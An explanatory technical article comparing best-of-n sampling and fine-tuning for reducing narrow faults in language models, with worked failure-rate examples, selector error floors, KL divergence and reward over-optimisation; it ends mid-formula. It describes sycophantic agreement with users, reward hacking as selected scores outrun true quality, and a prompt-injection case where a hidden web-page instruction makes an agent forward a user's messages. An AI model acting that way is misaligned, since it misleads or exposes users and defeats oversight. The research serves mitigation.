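# Best-of-n sampling versus gradient-based fine-tuning for correcting narrow failures in language models

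## Two ways to correct a specific fault

Best-of-n sampling and gradient-based fine-tuning are two ways to make a language model commit a particular fault less often. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, a separate scorer grades them, and the user sees only the reply with the highest grade. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Both techniques have many other uses, but they are direct alternatives when a model is good enough in general and has one describable fault, such as agreeing with users who are mistaken.

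### Why a fault has a rate

As Lambert describes in *Lecture 1* of his course on training chat models, a language model handles text as tokens (words or chunks of words), predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Each prediction gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a distribution π(y | x) over possible replies y to each prompt x, and a user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers.

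Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for a photo caption saying so. One sampled response may correct the error and the next may go along with it, so the fault on this prompt is best described by a probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour the elicitation probability. Many of the prompts they measured had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of the fault on prompt x.

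Testers can easily miss a fault that appears in only some samples. They often use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same reply. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives in to a user in 20% of samples, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so greedy decoding would give a measured rate of 0%. They drew 20 samples per question instead.

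Drawing only a few samples per prompt also misses many prompts that sometimes produce a fault. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with 5 samples per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The overall share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. More draws reveal more of these prompts because a prompt with fault probability p shows no fault in N draws with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, that probability is 95% with 5 draws and 22% with 150. Some of the extra prompts are probably labelling errors, since the automated judge's labels matched a human's on only 80% of a sample of 200 replies, and 150 draws per prompt create many chances for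 a false alarm. But the general finding, that the average stays steady even though prompts differ widely, does not depend on the exact count.

The wording of a user's objection also affects the fault rate. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization (2026)* reports a test of eleven objections to a model's answer, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The more aggressive objections produced more wrongful agreement. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an alternative answer in the objection raised the share of samples that matched the user's assertion by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the test format. A single figure for a model's fault rate is therefore an average over a particular set of prompts, and would change with a different set.

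### Narrow failures and missing abilities

A narrow failure is a single describable fault in an otherwise acceptable model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) studies ten such faults in small open models, and three of these faults are good examples.

- Sycophancy: the model gives way to a user's false belief, as with the Great Wall caption.
- Unsupported statements: asked to summarise a contract, the model adds a renewal date that appears nowhere in it.
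- Prompt injection: asked to summarise a web page, the model obeys an instruction that somebody has hidden in the page. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, list tool outputs and e-mails as other hiding places.

Finished models still have faults like these. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. The final versions abandoned correct answers under pushback 43% to 68% of the time. The test is demanding, with objections that escalate to cited sources, and the models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), so these rates should not be taken as typical of a large commercial system in everyday use.

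Lack of ability is a different problem, but it can produce the same behavior. A model that has never learned any organic chemistry will also agree with a false claim about a reaction. Removing the user's opinion would not help that model, which needs to learn chemistry. To separate the two cases, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion and incorrectly once the user stated a wrong one. They then looked inside the models for the parts that carry the user's opinion, and in Llama-3.1-8B found a small set of attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another). Disabling those heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy on the plain questions almost unchanged. In two other models,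 the signal was spread over more heads. This is fairly direct evidence that, on the screened questions, the right answer was available to the model and something was overriding it.

In practice, people decide by convention whether a model lacks a capability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded any benchmark on which the uncorrected model scored below 0.05, reasoning that a score near zero may indicate a missing capability. The threshold is arbitrary, and a single fault can fall on both sides of it. For example, a model may have learned the relevant fact well for most of the false claims it is given and not at all for a few.

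### What each remedy does

Best-of-n sampling uses a selector to choose among n replies from the original, uncorrected model. The model draws replies y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x, the selector gives each a score r(x, y), and the system returns the reply with the highest score. The model itself does not change, as Lambert stresses in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook. He adds that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which spend extra computation on each query. He also distinguishes best-of-n from rejection sampling, a close relative in which the developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected replies.

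The selector can be a program that checks answers, a classifier that flags the fault, or another language model acting as judge. Often it is a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons. People (or another AI system) look at two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits the scores so that

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of 2 means about an 88% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

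Fine-tuning adjusts the original model's weights using training data relevant to the fault. A loss function measures how far the model's behaviour is from the target set by the data. The training software computes the gradient, uses it to change each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many batches of data. The result is a new model, which answers each later prompt with a single sample. Training can take little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise the corrections and gave each attempt about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For sycophancy, 98% of the attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

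Forms of fine-tuning differ in the kind of data they use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example replies, which in this case politely deny that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Its loss is the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of each example, so the loss falls as the model assigns the example text a higher probability.

Preference optimisation uses pairs, a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. The common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Writing π₀ for the original model, its loss for one pair is

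−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Each ratio is the factor by which training has changed the probability of that reply. The loss falls when the factor for the better reply grows relative to the factor for the worse one. The constant β controls how close the trained model stays to the original.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no fixed set of replies to learn from. The model being trained writes its own, a scorer grades them, and the update raises the probability of those that did well. The scorer can be any of the selectors above. The usual objective is to maximise

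average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

a reward minus a charge for moving away from the original model.

The KL divergence in that penalty is important for comparing the two remedies. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over replies written by the new model, where π₀ is the original model, usually called the reference model in theory papers. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and log 2, or 0.69 nats, if every reply the new model gives is twice as probable as before. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows how practitioners estimate it: they draw replies from the new model, compute the log-probability of the same tokens under both models, and subtract. KL is just as meaningful for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged but gives the user replies from a different distribution than single draws. It measures only how far the distribution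 has moved, so a shift of half a nat may come entirely from correcting the fault or mostly from changing something else.

### A running example

A hypothetical model has only one fault, which is that it agrees with false claims in prompts. The prompts with such claims come in three kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Probability that a sample is faulty | Coverage | Contribution to overall rate |
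|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 points |
| Hard | 15% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 points |
| Always faulty | 5% | 1.0 | 0 | 5 points |
| All | 100% | | | 33% |

An easy prompt might mention a common misconception in passing, while in a hard one the user might insist that it is true and claim to be an expert. The prompts that always produce the fault could contain claims the model has learned wrongly or phrasing that triggers agreement, but which of these applies is not clear from the example.

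Coverage here is the probability that a single sample from the original model, on a given prompt, is free of the fault, so it equals 1 − p(x). It does not depend on the number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) uses the word differently, for the share of problems that at least one of many samples solves. That share grows with the number of samples. For one model on a set of software bugs, it rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

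Testing this model with one sample per prompt would give a fault rate of 33%, the same as for a model with p(x) = 0.33 on every prompt, but the two models need very different repairs. In the running example, nearly half of all faulty replies come from easy prompts, where the model is usually right, and about 15% come from prompts where it is never right.

### What the choice turns on

The choice between the two methods depends first on whether the model ever produces a good reply. Best-of-n sampling can only return a reply that the model has written, so it can't help on prompts where every reply is faulty. Fine-tuning can have the same limit. RL also uses the model's own samples, and 74% of the training methods in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study used text generated by the model being corrected. SFT on replies written by people can teach the model something new.

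Best-of-n sampling helps only if the selector can recognise a good reply among the candidates. A short program can check a sum. To catch a false claim about history, the selector must get the history right and be free of the fault it is meant to catch. The second condition can fail. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which both human raters and the reward models trained on their judgements favoured agreeable answers over correct ones. Bad judgements also harm fine-tuning, because they end up in the training data.

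A correction also has to work on new prompts. A fine-tuned model has seen some examples of the fault and has to generalise to the rest. Developers check this with a held-out test, which covers the same fault but played no part in building or choosing the correction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise. In best-of-n sampling, the selector has to generalise instead, to prompts that its makers did not foresee.

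Training can also unintentionally change other behaviour. In the same study, scores on an instruction-following test fell after all ten corrections.

Finally, the two methods differ in who pays and when. Best-of-n sampling requires generating and scoring n replies to every prompt for as long as the system runs, and the operator pays for this. Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, for data, computation and checking, and is paid by someone with access to the weights. A company that rents a model through an interface may not have that access, in which case best-of-n sampling may be the only one of the two methods it can use.

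## How best-of-n sampling lowers a failure rate

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies to the same prompt, scores them and returns the best, which gives the system several chances to avoid a fault. The replies have to be independent random draws, since greedy decoding would produce the same reply n times. The system breaks any tie for the top score at random.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as the probability that at least one sampled reply is good, times the probability that the selector then picks a good one. Drawing more replies raises the first factor. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not ensure that the selector picks a good reply. The easiest case to start with is a selector that never makes a mistake, because then only the first factor matters.

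### With a perfect selector

A perfect selector returns a clean reply whenever there is one, so the user gets a faulty reply only if all n candidates are faulty. Write c for the coverage of a prompt, which is 1 − p(x). A single draw is faulty with probability 1 − c, and the draws are independent, so

failure rate on one prompt = (1 − c)^n.

Papers on repeated sampling usually write p for the chance of a good reply and give the same formula as (1 − p)^n. The overall failure rate is the average of this quantity over prompts. In the running example, the three kinds of prompt contribute the following percentage points:

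| Kind of prompt | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80% of prompts, coverage 0.8) | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard (15%, coverage 0.2) | 12.0 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Always faulty (5%, coverage 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Overall failure rate | 33.0% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

On easy prompts, where each sample fails with probability 0.2, four samples lower the failure rate to 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. On hard prompts, where each sample fails with probability 0.8, four samples lower it only to 0.41, and 16 lower it to 0.03. Going from 16 samples to 64 requires 48 more replies per prompt and lowers the overall failure rate by 0.4 percentage points. Samples beyond 64 don't help, because the remaining failures are on prompts where the model never writes a clean reply.

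Putting the average failure rate into the formula gives too low a result when some prompts fail more often than others. A model that failed 33% of the time on every prompt would reach 0.33⁴, or 1.2%, with four samples, while the model in the example still fails 11.3% of the time. In a real case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

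Real prompts don't fall into three groups, and the average failure rate depends on how coverage is distributed among them. If coverage were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − c)^n would be 1/(n + 1), so each halving of the failure rate would take about twice as many samples. On any one prompt, by contrast, the rate falls exponentially. Iyengar derives the general result that the average failure rate falls only as a power of n if prompts with coverage near zero are common enough. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and found many problems with rare correct answers. For practical values of n, such a prompt is hard to tell apart from one with zero coverage. With a coverage of 0.001, for example, 64 samples contain a clean reply only 6% of the time.

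### With a detector that makes mistakes

Now replace the perfect selector with a detector that passes 95% of clean replies and 10% of faulty ones. The system returns one of the passed replies at random. For a single draw on a given prompt, let a be the probability that the reply is clean and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a clean passed reply is

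(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, a/s, is the share of passed replies that are clean, and it does not depend on n. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. The product therefore approaches a/s but cannot exceed it. In the running example, this sets the following floor on the failure rate.

| Kind of prompt | Clean and passed | Faulty and passed | Faulty share of passed replies | Contribution to overall rate |
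|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.78 = 2.6% | 2.1 points |
| Hard | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.27 = 29.6% | 4.4 points |
| Always faulty | 0 | 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 100% | 5.0 points |
| All | | | | 11.5% |

So no number of samples can bring the failure rate below about 11.5%, more than twice the floor for the perfect selector. If the system returns a random rejected reply when nothing passes, the rate is already down to 14.6% at n = 4 and 11.6% at n = 16.

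The detector's errors do the most damage on hard prompts. The detector is equally accurate on every prompt, but faulty replies outnumber clean ones four to one on hard prompts, so even a 10% error rate lets many through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that resampling can't reduce the probability that a wrong program passes its unit tests, so that probability limits accuracy however many samples are drawn. They also found that weaker models had more false passes on two coding benchmarks, which fits the arithmetic for hard prompts.

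A better detector lowers the floor substantially only if it passes fewer faulty replies. If it passed all clean replies instead of 95%, the floor would fall only from 11.5% to 11.2%. Requiring replies to pass two independent detectors of the original quality would lower it to 5.9%, because only 1% of faulty replies would pass both. Independent detectors are hard to get, though. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on another set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

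Many selectors give each reply a graded score, and the system returns the top-scoring reply instead of a random one that passed. The ceiling is then the share of clean replies among those with the highest scores. This can be higher or lower than a/s, depending on what kind of reply gets an extreme score. With some reward models, true quality starts to fall once n is large enough.

### If the system may decline to answer

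Suppose the system can decline when no candidate passes the detector, by handing the question to a person or admitting that it has no reliable answer. Each prompt then has three possible outcomes:

| Samples | Clean reply | Faulty reply | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 3.3% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 85.3% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

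With this option, extra samples increase the number of faulty replies that users see. On the always-faulty prompts, one faulty reply gets past the detector 10% of the time, but at least one of 16 does so 81% of the time. The extra samples also turn many refusals into clean replies, so the best n depends on how bad a faulty reply is compared with no reply. Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 3.1 points of clean replies and 3.6 points of faulty ones, which is not worthwhile if a false answer does real harm. Stroebl and colleagues similarly find that, for code, the best number of attempts is often below 10 once they penalize false passes.

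### The distribution that best-of-n produces

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution of replies that users receive, assuming a selector that never gives two replies the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. Reply y wins in the cases that make up the difference:

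π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

When the selector's own score is the judge and there are no ties, the best-of-n reply beats one fresh draw from the original model with probability n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the fresh draw come from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 replies is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n wins if any of its n candidates does. Ties count as half a win and lower the win rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. For n = 16, it is 94.1%. Another judge may prefer the selected replies much less often, because this figure only measures success by the score used to select them.

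For the KL divergence, rank each reply by its quantile v, the share of the model's replies that score below it. If every reply is very improbable, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and has density n·v^(n−1) for the best of n. The divergence between these two distributions is

∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, the formula gives log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though several earlier papers had treated it as exact. The formula can exceed the true divergence because a real model's reply covers a small interval of quantiles, and shifting probability within that interval doesn't change what the user reads.

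The formula can greatly overestimate the true divergence. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the selector prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, so as n grows, the better answer's probability rises from 1/2 towards 1. Because that probability at most doubles, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate against a fresh draw levels off at 75%, because half of the draws tie and a tie counts as half a win.

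For long replies, the formula is usually close. If no reply has a probability above δ, it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ = one in a million. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, for the capital of France, the formula's value was already well above their tighter bound at around 20 samples.

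For a narrow failure, the gap also depends on the kind of selector. A perfect fault detector, which scores replies only as clean or faulty, makes clean replies more common but leaves their relative proportions unchanged. In the running example with n = 16, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats on easy prompts, 1.44 on hard ones and zero on the always-faulty ones, for an average of 0.39. A general reward model that ranks every clean reply above every faulty one, but gives each reply its own score, produces the same failure rate. If the replies are long, however, it moves the distribution by nearly 1.84 nats on every kind of prompt. The extra movement is toward other features the reward model scores highly, such as length or a warmer tone.

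### Softer selection

*Soft best-of-n* draws n replies as before but picks one at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always returning the top one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) sets the probability of returning reply i proportional to exp(r(x, yᵢ)/λ), where the constant λ is a temperature. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero, and it approaches sampling from the original model as λ grows, because all n replies become equally likely to be picked.

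With n fixed, λ gives finer control over how far the distribution moves. As n grows with λ fixed, the result approaches π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact optimum of the reinforcement learning objective from the introduction, with λ in place of β. The KL divergence from that optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, for scores between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 16 samples, this bound is 0.09 nats at λ = 0.5 but 344 nats at λ = 0.1, so it is useful only when selection is fairly gentle.

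Soft selection is a disadvantage when the selector is reliable. Suppose a perfect selector scores clean replies 1 and faulty ones 0, with λ = 0.5. A clean candidate then gets about 7.4 times the weight of a faulty one, and even with unlimited samples the running example would still have a failure rate of 12.9%, against 5.0% for ordinary best-of-n. Soft selection makes more sense when the scores are doubtful. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) study another method for handling doubtful scores, which penalizes replies that the original model would be unlikely to write.

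### Selection by block

The system can also select block by block, drawing n versions of the next block of tokens, keeping the best one, and continuing from there. This can be much more efficient when a long reply has many separate chances to go wrong. Suppose a contract summary has 20 sentences, each with an independent 5% chance of containing an unsupported statement. The probability that a summary has no unsupported statements is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a perfect selector and four complete summaries to choose from, the user still gets a faulty one 17% of the time. Choosing the best of four versions of each sentence generates the same amount of text and lowers the failure rate to about 0.01%.

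*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes a simplified model in which symbols are independent and a sequence's score is the average over its symbols. It proves that when choosing among whole sequences, which the paper calls "blockwise" sampling, the number of samples needed to raise the score by a fixed amount grows exponentially with length. Choosing symbol by symbol avoids this growth. Symbols in real text are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, so the size of the advantage does not carry over directly.

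Block selection needs a selector that can score an unfinished reply. This may be easy for unsupported statements, where each sentence can be compared with the contract. It is harder for sycophancy, because a reply that opens with "I can see why you'd think that" may end in either a correction or agreement. Frequent selection can also move the output distribution further from the original model's. Beirami and colleagues bound the KL divergence by the average number of blocks times the formula for a single selection. For the 20 sentences with n = 4, the bound is 12.7 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among whole summaries.

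### Drawing in small batches

Fixing n in advance wastes samples because easy prompts need few. The system can instead draw replies until one is acceptable. With a perfect selector and a limit of 16 draws, the running example averages 1.25 draws on easy prompts, 4.9 on hard ones and 16 on always-faulty ones. The overall average is about 2.5 draws per prompt, with the same 5.4% failure rate as drawing 16 every time.

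Stopping early requires an absolute standard. A reward model trained on comparisons can rank replies without showing whether the best one is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting labelers reject both replies in a comparison and by setting the reward scale so that a score above zero means "acceptable". The system draws a small batch, compares the best reply so far with a threshold, and either stops or draws another batch. If no reply passes before the system reaches its sampling limit, it can return the best one or decline to answer.

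Rho and Lee tested this on a small model that continues film reviews, where an acceptable continuation is one with positive sentiment. Under ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable replies that the reward model rated as acceptable rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Using two batches of 16 with a strict threshold reduced that number to 63, but the share of acceptable replies recognised as such also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%. With a lenient threshold, the method saved 22% of the running time but let through 225 unacceptable replies, slightly more than ordinary best-of-n. Because the experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers, it shows how the trade-off works but gives little idea of its size for a fault like sycophancy.

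The more draws the system needs before a reply passes, the more likely that reply is to be faulty. In the running example, with the 95%/10% detector and one draw at a time, a reply that passes on the first draw is faulty 5% of the time. One that passes on the tenth, after nine rejections, is faulty 61% of the time, because a prompt with nine rejected replies is almost certainly a hard or always-faulty one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When people rechecked answers that had passed an automatic checker, the share of false passes was higher on problems that had needed more samples. It therefore makes sense to make the threshold stricter as the search goes on, as Rho and Lee do in their strict version.

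### Practical limits

Ordinary best-of-n generates all n replies even for prompts that the model would have answered well the first time. Above some volume of traffic, fine-tuning is cheaper.

Best-of-n sampling also makes users wait. Generating the candidates in parallel helps, but *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) explains that a larger batch can still take longer. Some candidates may have to queue for a busy server, the batch finishes only when its longest reply does, and each extra reply slightly slows the others that the server is generating at the same time. Drawing one reply at a time uses the fewest samples but can take the longest. As a compromise, the paper proposes drawing at most two batches. The system draws the second only if the best score so far is below a threshold, which is lower if the first batch was slow. In simulations, this method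 matched the quality of ordinary best-of-n with less sampling and waiting time combined.

Chat products usually show a reply word by word as the model writes it. Best-of-n over whole replies rules this out, because the system must score every candidate before it can choose one to show. Block selection allows partial streaming, one block at a time.

Best-of-n can make a fault worse when the model can take actions, such as sending e-mail or making payments. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages, and the model obeys it in 20% of samples. If all 16 candidates carry out their actions before one is selected, the chance that at least one forwards the messages is 97%, and selecting a well-behaved candidate afterwards does not undo the forwarding. The system therefore has to choose among proposed actions before carrying any out, or run each candidate in an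 isolated copy of the environment.

Finally, best-of-n sampling leaves the fault in the weights, so the original failure rate returns in any application that calls the model without the selector, and for anyone who obtains a copy of the weights. But because the selector is separate, a developer needs to update only the reward model when preferences change, as Ichihara and colleagues point out.

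## What happens when the selector is wrong

With a detector that only passes or rejects replies, extra samples lower the failure rate towards a floor set by the detector. With a selector that gives graded scores, however, extra samples can make the fault more common again past some value of n, because the score of the returned reply keeps rising while its true quality falls. This over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, affects fine-tuning as well as best-of-n sampling.

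### Why the winner's score is too high

Write the score of a reply as

score = true quality + error.

Suppose all replies to a prompt are equally good and the selector's scoring error for each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The error averages zero over single draws. But best-of-n returns a reply with an error of +1 unless all n candidates have −1, so the winner's average error is 1 − 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for two samples and 0.875 for four. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

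Real replies also differ in quality. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner's averages are:

| Samples | Score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

The winner's score splits between quality and error in proportion to their variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this for normal distributions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the error's standard deviation were twice that of quality, a fifth of the winner's score would come from quality.

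The score in this example is increasingly misleading, but the user still gains from every extra sample. Quality falls only if large errors are concentrated among the highest scores. On an easy prompt from the running example, 20% of samples agree with the user's false claim. Suppose that 1% of replies agree so fluently and confidently that the selector scores them 1.0, while clean replies get 0.8 and the other faulty replies, 19% of the total, get 0.2. The selector then returns a faulty reply if at least one of the n candidates is a persuasive faulty reply or if all n are ordinary faulty ones, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.19ⁿ.

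| Samples | 1 | 3 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20.0% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% |

The best choice is n = 3, and from n = 23 the user sees more faulty replies than with no selection. Yet this selector would do well in an ordinary test, because when given one clean and one faulty reply from the model, it scores the clean one higher 95% of the time.

### Selecting for sycophancy

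Reward models can plausibly have this kind of error because they learn from human judgements, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 to label the replies for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

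"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) used the reward model from Claude 2's training to choose among up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model. Selection reduced two forms of sycophancy, namely adopting the user's wrong answer to a question and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A general reward model can therefore lower the fault rate even if it is somewhat biased. But the Claude 2 reward model did consistently worse than the same model with a short exchange placed before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees.

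A harder test used 266 misconceptions and a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an oracle that always ranks truthful replies first, the figure was about 25%. The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 replies is truthful, so for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model must have written at least one truthful reply, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

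The error seems to have come partly from a bias towards well-developed replies. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored it below a correction that explained why the user was wrong. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic reply above the correction with an explanation 45% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a more local effect in three preference datasets. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins were often where agreement was appropriate. A selector's usefulness against sycophancy therefore depends on how it scores replies to users who are wrong, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

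### How quality rises and falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation on a large scale. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) stood in for people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and used these to improve a GPT-3 model by best-of-n or by RL. The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gain in gold score as

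best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d),

where the constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that the shape is more than a convenient fit.

Setting the derivative of the gain to zero gives both peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. For RL, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

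Past the peak, best-of-n loses its gain slowly, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak were at d = 2, it would occur at about 147 samples. Increasing n to 1,000 would lose only about 5% of the peak gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million samples. But these figures are averages over a broad mix of prompts, and the failure rate for one fault can rise much faster, as in the persuasive-reply example.

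In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-n per nat of KL divergence. Best-of-n changes a reply's probability only according to its rank in the selector's scores, whereas training can also change features that don't affect the score, which adds to the KL divergence. Each RL step also starts from the model the previous step produced, so the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This does not make RL safer, because at equal proxy scores the two methods' gold-score curves looked much more alike, although RL reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to RL had about the same effect as stopping early, with no measurable gain in gold score at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

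Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, so a selector trained on a small set of examples of one fault may also perform poorly.

The gold model was itself an imperfect judge. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55. The experiments therefore measure the gap between two reward models, but not any gap between the gold model and people.

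### Why rare errors matter

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline for a single prompt, using ε², the selector's mean squared error over single draws from the original model. Developers usually test selectors in a similar way, on ordinary samples, and this average can hide large errors on rare replies. With scores between 0 and 1, ε² = 0.0025 could mean an error of 0.05 on every reply, which would do little harm, or an error of 1 on one reply in 400 and no error on the rest. Sixteen samples would include such a reply 4% of the time, and 400 samples would 63% of the time. In general, a fraction 1/n of replies can have an error of ε√n without changing ε², and n samples will probably include one of them.

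Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy is, for scores between 0 and 1 and ignoring constant factors,

C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

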